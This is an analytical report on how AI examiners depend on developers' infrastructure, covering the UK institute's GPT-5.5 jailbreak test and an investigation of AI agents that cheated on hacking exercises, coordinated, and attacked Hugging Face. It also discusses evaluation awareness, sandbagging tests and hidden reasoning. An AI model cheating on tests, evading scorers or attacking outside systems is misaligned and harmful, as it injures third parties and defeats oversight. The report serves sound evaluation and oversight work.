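# Regulator independence when examining AI models on the developer's own infrastructure

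## What examiners depend on when the developer runs the model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders, including regulators, government institutes and private evaluation organisations, examine these models before and after release. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and test whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Nearly all of these examiners leave the model on the developer's computers. They send it requests over a connection the developer runs, known as API access, or in a few recent cases work from inside the developer's offices.

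The developer supplies the servers, software tools and accounts, and often office space and staff help. An examiner who relies on these can be honest, skilled and well funded and still reach a wrong conclusion, because the company under examination controls much of what the examiner sees. Auditors, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have faced versions of this problem for decades. AI adds another difficulty because a model is software that its owner can alter between requests without the examiner noticing.

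### Why the model stays with the developer

The working part of a trained model is its weights, a huge set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, and weights can be copied as easily as any other file. In February 2023 Meta sent its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A company cannot recall a file that strangers have already downloaded. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, classes the leak as accidental exposure, one of seven security risks it links to outside access. The others include theft, stolen login credentials and accounts that stay open after the work has ended.

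Examiners without access to the weights can still learn, or leak, a good deal about a model. Log-probabilities, for example, show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

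The risk of theft is a sound reason to keep the weights on the developer's servers, but it justifies little else. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, concede that some of their threats are hypothetical and that their examples do not all come from outside evaluations. LLaMA is the example that fits best, and in that case Meta had sent the weights outside the company. An examiner can also study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the risk of theft does not by itself justify shallow access. It is even less relevant to who sets the dates of an examination or who edits the report.

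Security can favour bringing the examiner on site. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site to remote work because it gives full control over access to weights and training data. They thought it unfeasible at the time, mainly because states would resist letting foreign inspectors in. A year later METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had a staff member working inside Anthropic. Working on site best protects the model, but it also makes the examiner most dependent on the developer.

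Even if a developer handed over a model's weights, few examiners could do much with them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the computers, datasets and test software needed for an evaluation belong largely to the companies under evaluation or to institutions in a few rich countries. They separate design authority (deciding what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, funding and model access that the test runs on). They looked for both in twelve African evaluation projects and in three joint exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. In the joint exercises, the institutes that took the lead also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili for one exercise, but no document shows that it ran a model. The African projects that had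 design authority without infrastructure authority were never more than partly independent. The division of labour is real, but this result follows partly from the researchers' definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's consent, and they worked from published documents.

Weights and computers would still not be enough. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that examiners will frequently also need the surrounding software to run a model in its normal environment. Some of the evidence exists only in the developer's live systems. Developers now use their own models heavily for research and programming, and the risk from this use depends on the models' tasks and permissions and on who monitors them. A developer could rebuild that environment for a remote examiner, but Charnock,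 Williams and colleagues, in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), doubt that the examiner could easily verify the copy, because the original keeps changing.

Training leaves evidence of the same kind. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An examiner can learn of such a rise only from checkpoints, the copies of a model that the developer saves during training. A tendency that was clear halfway through training may not appear in the released model.

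### Five dependences

Developer-supplied infrastructure is a bundle, and its parts can mislead an examiner in different ways.

An examiner who tests a model on the developer's servers has to trust that the answers come from the right served configuration, meaning the exact model version, safeguards and settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body without legal powers over developers, published its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then received a newer checkpoint. The newer checkpoint was better at hacking and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. The first results were accurate, but they described a weaker model. Nobody hid anything in that case, but evaluators often aren't told when a model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) lists providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model when their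 servers are overloaded, and updates during a test that invalidate earlier results. Outsiders have few ways to verify either.

Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, before a test begins. A matching hash shows that the file is the right one, but a different model could still be answering the requests unless something ties the answers to that file. One way to do this is with an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read.

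An examiner can measure only what the available tools allow. If an examiner can only send requests and sees no instance of a dangerous behaviour in 3,000 answers, they can say with 95% confidence that it occurs less than about once in 1,000. That is a poor bound for a product with millions of users. Log-probabilities would give a tighter estimate from fewer samples, but the developer has to switch them on. Brundage and colleagues also record complaints about low limits on the number of requests, which make the bound worse.

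Examiners also depend on the developer's engineers to pull the logs, choose which ones to hand over and explain what the fields mean. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask how the datasets they were using had been produced and request a fuller set of transcripts. An engineer can leave out an important file without meaning to mislead, because they don't know it is important. Examiners are most dependent on the developer when they accept a written assurance that they cannot check. In 2025, OpenAI assured METR in writing that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

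The schedule determines whether examiners have time to investigate unexpected results. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, examiners can run the tests they brought, but they usually cannot build a new one to investigate something odd or rerun one that broke. Allowing more time can delay the release. If examiners start earlier instead, their thorough results may apply to a version that nobody will use, because developers keep changing a model in the last weeks before release.

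A developer usually has the right to redact sensitive information from a report before publication. A contract can also let the developer withdraw before the findings are published, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest such exit clauses as a way to reassure companies that are nervous about taking part. But if developers can withdraw when the findings are unfavorable, readers will see mostly favorable reports and have less reason to trust each one. For regular use, the same researchers recommend only a narrow redaction right, with the evaluator keeping editorial control and stating whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

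### Three levels of access

Most debate about outside examinations has concerned the tools, particularly how far into the model an examiner may look. With black-box access, an examiner sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets them see and alter its internals, and grey-box access lies between the two. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine these types of access with the information and time an examiner receives to define three access levels.

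| Level | What the examiner gets | What the examiner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Answers and the model's written reasoning; checkpoints; a variant without safety training; the ability to turn safety filters off; at least 20 business days | Basic assurance. Obvious dangers will probably show up; finding none is weak evidence about hidden ones |
| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | All of AL1, plus further training of the model on the examiner's own data, log-probabilities, the filters' responses and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do, and more precise findings about where its safeguards fail |
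| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | All of AL2, plus full access to internal signals and to the filters themselves, a breakdown of the training data, complete internal test reports and more than 20 business days | The most accurate assessment available, with a better chance of finding hidden behaviour and a check on the developer's own reported results |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters because a model that fails at a dangerous task may be unable to do it or may be refusing. Further training on suitable examples can bring out an ability that prompting missed. AL3 helps with worse cases, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) or a model that underperforms on purpose when it detects a test. Researchers have shown the value of white-box methods mostly on models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues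 knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model.

They match the levels to three phrases in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they say the code leaves room for others. Even AL1 requires more than examiners often get, and the week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be too short to meet it, regardless of the other requirements.

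The levels describe how much of a model the examiner can see, but not whose machine it runs on. An examiner with AL3 access through the developer's interface learns a great deal about whichever model the developer is serving. If that is the wrong model, the detail doesn't help, and it may make the examiner more confident than the evidence warrants.

### Independent judgement and legal power

Accountants have long considered how an examiner can depend on a client and still be credible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2021) expects auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Independence in fact means judging without undue influence. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would make outsiders doubt that independence, so even an honest auditor can lack it. The Commission's test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant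 facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgement.

IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* sets out the five threats identified in the accounting profession's international code: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. They apply fairly well to AI evaluation. An evaluator who needs the same developer's permission for their next project has an interest in staying welcome. One who advised on a safeguard and later tests it is reviewing their own work. Someone who spends months working among the developer's engineers will probably come to like them.

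The accountants' tests concern only the examiner, while the five dependences also concern the evidence, so the tests don't cover the case where an impartial examiner gets the wrong checkpoint. Adan and colleagues come closer with a definition made for AI. They call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests themselves and to keep doing so over time. By that standard, hardly any outside examination of a closed frontier model is fully independent today.

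Examiners also differ in legal power. A regulator is a public body that can demand information or impose consequences, while an invited evaluator has only what the developer agreed to. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion. Most examiners of frontier models are invited, including some government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements. The European AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to examine models. Illinois's SB 315 falls between these arrangements because it requires large developers to have their compliance audited every year, but by a third party they hire themselves.

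The legal power to compel access does not by itself make a regulator less dependent on the developer. A regulator that orders a company to open its API receives answers from the same servers as an invited evaluator would, and can see no more of what lies behind them. Its power helps when something looks wrong, because it can demand missing logs and penalise a refusal. An invited evaluator can only ask again, publish a complaint if its contract allows, or end the evaluation.

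### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much can depend on the served configuration. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. If the configuration is faithful, meaning it matches the model the examiner set out to judge, the test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time. If the configuration is not faithful, perhaps because an extra filter is running or the checkpoint is old, the test detects a dangerous model only 10% of the time. The test never flags a safe model as dangerous.

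In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. All the safe ones pass. The remaining step is to count how many dangerous ones also pass.

| Served configuration | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly faithful | 10% of 200 = 20 | 800 + 20 = 820 | 20 ÷ 820 = 2.4% |
| 30% chance of not being faithful | 10% of 140 + 90% of 60 = 14 + 54 = 68 | 800 + 68 = 868 | 68 ÷ 868 = 7.8% |
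| Certainly not faithful | 90% of 200 = 180 | 800 + 180 = 980 | 180 ÷ 980 = 18.4% |

If the configuration is faithful, a clean result cuts the chance of danger from 20% to 2.4%, which is good reason to be less concerned. An unfaithful configuration lowers it only to 18.4%, so the examiner has learned almost nothing. The middle row shows the usual case, in which the examiner trusts the developer fairly well but cannot check. A 30% chance that the configuration is unfaithful more than triples the risk that remains after a clean result, compared with a configuration known to be faithful.

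An innocent error weakens a clean result exactly as much as deceit of the same frequency. In the middle row, the same 54 dangerous models pass because of a bad configuration whether a manager swapped the model or an engineer left the wrong setting on by mistake. It also makes no difference if the developer cheats only when the model is dangerous, because safe models pass in any case and only the share of dangerous models served wrongly matters. Trusting the developer's honesty therefore removes only part of the doubt. Error may well be the more common problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration issue kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and nothing in that account suggests bad faith.

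Running the test again helps little, because the second run mostly repeats whatever was wrong with the first. If the second run is also clean, and the two runs are independent apart from sharing a configuration, the 7.8% falls to 5.9%. Confirming after a single run that the configuration was faithful lowers the 7.8% to 2.4%.

When examiners depend on the developer to run the model, alarming results are more reliable than reassuring ones. In the example, a positive finding proves danger whatever the configuration, because the test has no false alarms. Real tests do have some, and a wrong configuration can produce them, but an examiner who has watched a model carry out an attack knows that at least one version of the model can do it. Dependence on the developer therefore mainly weakens reassuring results, which are what developers and governments most often want from an examination.

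Examiners who cannot establish what they tested need a way to report that. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that legislators treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. In the invented example, an examiner who could not rule out the bottom row would have to report insufficient evidence instead of a pass.

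## The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. AISI had already tested how well the model could hack and whether its safeguards would stop customers from using that ability. The hacking tests gave clear results. In the safeguards test, AISI's experts got past the safeguards. OpenAI then changed them and released the model, although AISI had not been able to check the changed version.

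### What the institute tested

Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that the company published with the model. OpenAI gave AISI two checkpoints, one of which it described as representative of the launch model. The other refused fewer cyber requests, so that AISI could measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks within five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error are wide (12.9 and 19.8 percentage points) because the task set is small. The figures are consistent with 19 and 15 tasks solved out of 21. In one attempt out of ten, GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It failed on a simulated industrial control system. According to OpenAI, AISI gave two cautions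 about the results. The simulated networks lack many of the defences of real ones, so success there may not carry over. But the model was still improving when it reached the cap on how much text it could process, so an attacker who let it process more might get better results.

The safeguards work in layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks answers that are high-risk under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI may review or ban accounts that keep triggering these systems, and it gives vetted security professionals looser limits. A mistake in any layer can change what a tester sees.

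AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long tasks where the model works through many turns. OpenAI's role in supplying the queries hardly weakens the finding that the safeguards failed, but if AISI had found no jailbreak, readers would have needed to know how demanding a test those queries were.

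Six hours is hard to judge by itself. For certain kinds of request, AISI has found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time also depends on the attacker. AISI's team are professionals, and a criminal without their experience would probably need longer, but one who bought or copied a finished jailbreak would need almost no time.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The version it provided for the recheck had what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue", so AISI could not verify the final configuration. OpenAI doesn't explain the issue further. The phrase could mean a filter left off, an old classifier or an account with the wrong permissions. OpenAI has also made a configuration mistake in its own tests. In September 2026, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, it corrected the model's published scores on a health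 benchmark because of a misconfiguration.

### What the result meant for the released model

AISI's test showed that one skilled team could get round the safeguards of an earlier configuration of GPT-5.5 in less than a working day. It did not establish whether the released configuration stopped that jailbreak, or whether the team could have found a new one in another six hours.

OpenAI reports that outside red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, also tested the safeguards, and that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". That statement does not cover AISI's jailbreak, because OpenAI describes AISI's test separately. Blocking known attacks is also weaker evidence than withstanding new ones.

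*GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary by Shakeel Hashim published in the newsletter Transformer the week of the release, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the final safeguards worked. Hashim acknowledged that they might well work and that request monitoring and account bans gave further protection, but objected that a company could release a model without an independent check of its final safeguards. AISI already had the jailbreak, and retrying it on a correctly configured copy should have taken hours. A search for new jailbreaks would have taken longer, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for either test.

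AISI's work on the next model, GPT-5.6, gives some idea of what a proper recheck might have found. This time AISI tested in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. OpenAI also let AISI see the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected that further work would find similar ones.

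A single round of fixes to GPT-5.5 therefore probably stopped the known jailbreak but left others that could still be found. The comparison with GPT-5.6 isn't exact, because AISI could see much more of that model's safeguards than an ordinary attacker, which makes jailbreaks easier to develop. But GPT-5.6 had also undergone more preparation, including over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

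Later safeguards appear stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, against 57% for GPT-5.5. The prompts came from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so GPT-5.5 was bound to do badly. Four private red-teaming organisations also found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI judges severity first by whether an attack gets past its policies, then by whether the model remains capable while under attack. These criteria are sensible, but the developer wrote them, and a reader can't tell how many less severe jailbreaks failed to meet them.

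### How long examiners get

OpenAI gives no dates for AISI's test of GPT-5.5, but it says that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had the model from 2 to 9 April, which is six weekdays. AISI and Apollo Research had slightly less time, under a week, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio tested two checkpoints that differed slightly from the model released two weeks later, and planned to repeat its tests on the released model. OpenAI had turned off the biological content filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused often enough to limit the analysis of one set of tasks. SecureBio did not systematically test whether the safeguards resisted jailbreaks.

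The four private red teams started testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026. On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to a small group of partners, which its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says it did at the request of the US government. By then the red teams had had 17 weekdays, just short of the 20 business days in the European code of practice. They continued working during the preview, for a total of more than a month. A staged release gives testers more time while some customers already use the model, but those customers then have a model that may still contain a dangerous flaw.

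Examiners need more time as models improve, because the tests take longer. OpenAI reports that when its experts set GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human guidance, the model took 29 hours to succeed against a build that turned out to lack some normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An examiner with a five-day window could complete fewer than three such runs one after another. Running many at once helps, if the developer allows enough requests. The alternative is to cut each run short, but AISI has shown that the limit on computing changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the field appears to progress. AISI has also published a tool that stops a test early where the estimate is already stable, which leaves some time for the uncertain parts.

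### Telling which model is running from its answers

An examiner who is unsure which model a developer is serving can try to identify it through a statistical comparison of its answers. Asking the model for its name is useless, because it repeats whatever name its training or instructions have given it.

The examiner collects answers to a fixed set of prompts from a copy known to be genuine, then sends the same prompts to the service under test. A formula expresses the difference between the two sets of answers as one number. Models vary their answers from run to run, so even two identical models will give a number above zero. To learn how large the number gets by chance, the examiner pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, measures the difference again and repeats this many times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the examiner concludes that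 the models are different. This method will wrongly flag a genuine model about 5% of the time.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this method on several kinds of alteration, such as compressing a model or training it further. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and eleven gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of those.

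Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can collect reference answers from the genuine model. Only the developer can do this for a closed model. AISI could compare GPT-5.5's answers with those it gives a week later, or compare the released product's answers with ones saved from the earlier checkpoint. Either comparison would reveal a change but not its cause, and developers often make harmless changes.

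Rare differences are also easy to miss. If a missing filter affects one ordinary request in 1,000, an examiner who sends 250 ordinary requests has only about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰) of seeing an affected answer. The examiner can improve the odds by using prompts that should trigger the filter, but then has to know how the correct filter would respond.

A service that sends only some requests to a different model is even harder to catch. If it diverts 10% of them, the measured difference is a tenth of what it would be if it diverted them all. Random variation in the measurement shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so the examiner needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based on text alone had difficulty detecting this kind of random substitution and compressed models.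 Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence where the provider disclosed them.

A provider could also recognise the examiner's account and give it special treatment. After release, the examiner can check for this by signing up as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers from the two accounts. This comparison isn't possible before release, because the model has no ordinary customers yet.

These tests could not have helped AISI recheck GPT-5.5, because the final safeguards were new, OpenAI had the only reliable copy, and AISI had no genuine answers to compare against. AISI would not need such answers if the hardware produced a signed record of which code ran, a method Google has tried with a Gemini model.

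### When the model notices the test

Testing the right model can still give a misleading result if the model detects the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call detecting a test "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found such remarks at a moderate or higher level in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

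In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50%, to see whether it would hide its ability. It scored 99.6%. OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 52% of those samples, and in some of them the model identified it as a test for deception. Without the incentive, the share showing awareness was zero. The high score may therefore reflect honesty, or the model may have answered honestly because it recognized the test.

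With GPT-5.6, the remarks appeared in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The 43% is nearly double the figure published in April, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which checkpoint and tests Apollo uses. OpenAI reports Apollo's warning that the fall could mean either that the model noticed fewer tests or that it wrote down its suspicions less often. In one of Apollo's tests for hidden ability, GPT-5.6 was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A wrong guess may change the model's behaviour in a way the examiner didn't expect, which is harder to correct for than the effect of a right guess.

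Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI replays tasks from its own staff's coding work with a new model in place of the old one. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 8.83% of these replays, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Different models did the original work, so the replay may not explain the whole difference. For the smaller GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI excluded every task where any of the three models it was comparing had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, almost the same reduction as before the exclusion. This suggests that voiced suspicion explains little of the reduction, but the check can't rule out an effect from suspicion the models didn't voice.

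It is becoming more plausible that a model could suspect it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. OpenAI measured how often models can follow an instruction about the form or content of their own reasoning, for instance to think about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 did so in 1.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 to include incriminating information in its reasoning. An examiner who reads only the written reasoning therefore has less reason to trust that reasoning than before, although neither result proves that Astra hides its awareness of tests.

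An examiner working from text alone can at best repeat Apollo's warning about the two possible readings. With white-box access, an examiner can read the model's internal signals and look for the pattern that accompanies the thought "this is a test", whether or not the model writes the thought down. The examiner can then suppress the pattern and run the test again. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on noticing the test. The method has weaknesses, since the pattern may represent something slightly different from that thought, and suppressing it may disturb other abilities. If the model is closed, only the developer can provide the access.

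Some of the clues come from the examiner's side. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sealed test environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Examiners can fix leaks like these without the developer's help.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating on it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 that it did not consider its main measurement of the model's ability robust. By OpenAI's account, METR then used other test results and incident reports that OpenAI had shared. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR became more dependent on the developer's evidence because it could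 not rely on its own main measurement.

### Models that anyone can download

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets access to closed American models much as AISI does, through voluntary agreements with their developers. For its biological and cyber tests of GPT-5.5, it had a representative launch checkpoint and versions with fewer refusals. Its cyber experts used the launch checkpoint and, when that refused a request, switched to a version with fewer refusals. They saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. The biological tests, which the center ran with other parts of the US government, showed no sign of a broad increase in dangerous ability compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. The public knows these results from OpenAI's own summary.

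Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The center can run such a model on its own computers without asking the developer, so it largely avoids depending on the developer's infrastructure, and nobody at the company can edit the result. The center can also confirm that it has the published file, train away the model's refusals itself, take as long as it likes and repeat the test a year later.

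Examiners need money and skill to run a model themselves. The larger version of DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, according to Transformer. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 1.6 terabytes of memory. An examiner who sets up a model badly may also make it look weaker than it is. Findings about a downloaded model don't automatically apply to the company's own app, which may add filters that the download lacks.

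In July 2026, AISI and the center jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found it behind the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. That month AISI also reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on such tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek had estimated that its own model was three to six months behind the frontier overall, which roughly agrees with AISI's measurement. The closed models' results still depend on which versions the American developers served to examiners. If an extra filter or an old checkpoint lowered a closed model's score, the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

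A US government office might also prefer to find that Chinese models lag behind. Public weights protect well against that kind of bias, because a laboratory in another country can download the same file and repeat the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints the center used.

An evaluator that tests models on its own systems is responsible for what happens there. In 2026, during what it called a routine cyber evaluation, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (reaching a target through software it relies on). AISI published an incident report and tightened its security. A developer worried about handing over a powerful model can reasonably cite this incident, though it's a better argument for secure test facilities than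 for keeping every test on the developer's premises.

### Ties to the industry

Critics doubt that such institutes are independent of the companies they examine, because the companies choose whether to give them access and the institutes have other links to the industry. AISI has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. The Transformer issue that criticized the GPT-5.5 test also noted that a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher was reportedly set to direct the US center in the spring of 2026, before the Commerce Department changed its mind. Hashim objected less to these links than to the institutes' lack of power, since even a perfectly impartial institute could not make a company act on its findings.

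The best reply is the institutes' record. OpenAI's own system card includes AISI's finding that it could jailbreak GPT-5.6 in every round, and that it expected more jailbreaks to come. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 and more likely to respect security boundaries. Less than four weeks later AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be right, since they come from different tests, but an institute anxious to please OpenAI would be unlikely to have published the second. The links with developers also have a practical justification. Few people outside the large developers know how to test these models, so a government that refused to work with those developers or hire their staff would have a weaker institute.

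This record is good evidence of independence in fact, at least for AISI. The partnerships still count against independence in appearance, and publishing unwelcome results does not address Hashim's point about power. Governments can have some influence without a statute: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview after a request from the US government. But the US government has far more leverage over an American company than a British research institute does. AISI had no comparable way to delay GPT-5.5 until OpenAI supplied a working copy of the final safeguards.

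## Six days at OpenAI: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

AISI examined GPT-5.5 from outside OpenAI. A few months later, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate from inside its offices.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and fail them. They attacked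 Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the scorer, although OpenAI's setup had no such check. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. On 20 July, about a week after the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

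Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated the attack without any legal powers. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they are unusually open about the limits of their work.

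### The questions OpenAI agreed to

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

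OpenAI's question about ExploitGym was fair. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But because training was out of scope, the investigators could trace the misbehaviour to the test but not to how OpenAI had trained the model.

They also could not fully answer that question. One way to test whether the hacking theme mattered would be to give the same model an equally long and equally impossible task in another field. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Greenblatt said they could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Cutting off access to a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible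 precaution, but OpenAI had encrypted the model rather than destroyed it, so it could in principle have allowed supervised tests on a sealed machine.

The public therefore relies on OpenAI for what it knows about the role of training. In its report, OpenAI describes rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to the main model, and admits that training then reinforced the behaviour. A company has little reason to invent such a finding, but outsiders can't tell how complete it is. Michael Chen, an AI adviser in the California governor's emergency services office, responded by calling for a third-party "deep dive" into the training findings, according to MINT Research.

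OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been using improvised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript (the record of what an agent did and reasoned) from before 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days between 26 June and 6 July.

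The end date also weakened the evidence from inside the period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so they could have edited or deleted earlier messages. The investigators thought this unlikely, because the attempts they had seen had failed and the agents had little reason to try. To check, they would have needed transcripts from the week OpenAI had excluded.

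The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal that asked for much more, prompted by this attack and by 44 earlier cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation in depth.

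| What METR's proposal called for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for 7 to 13 July, from the third visit |
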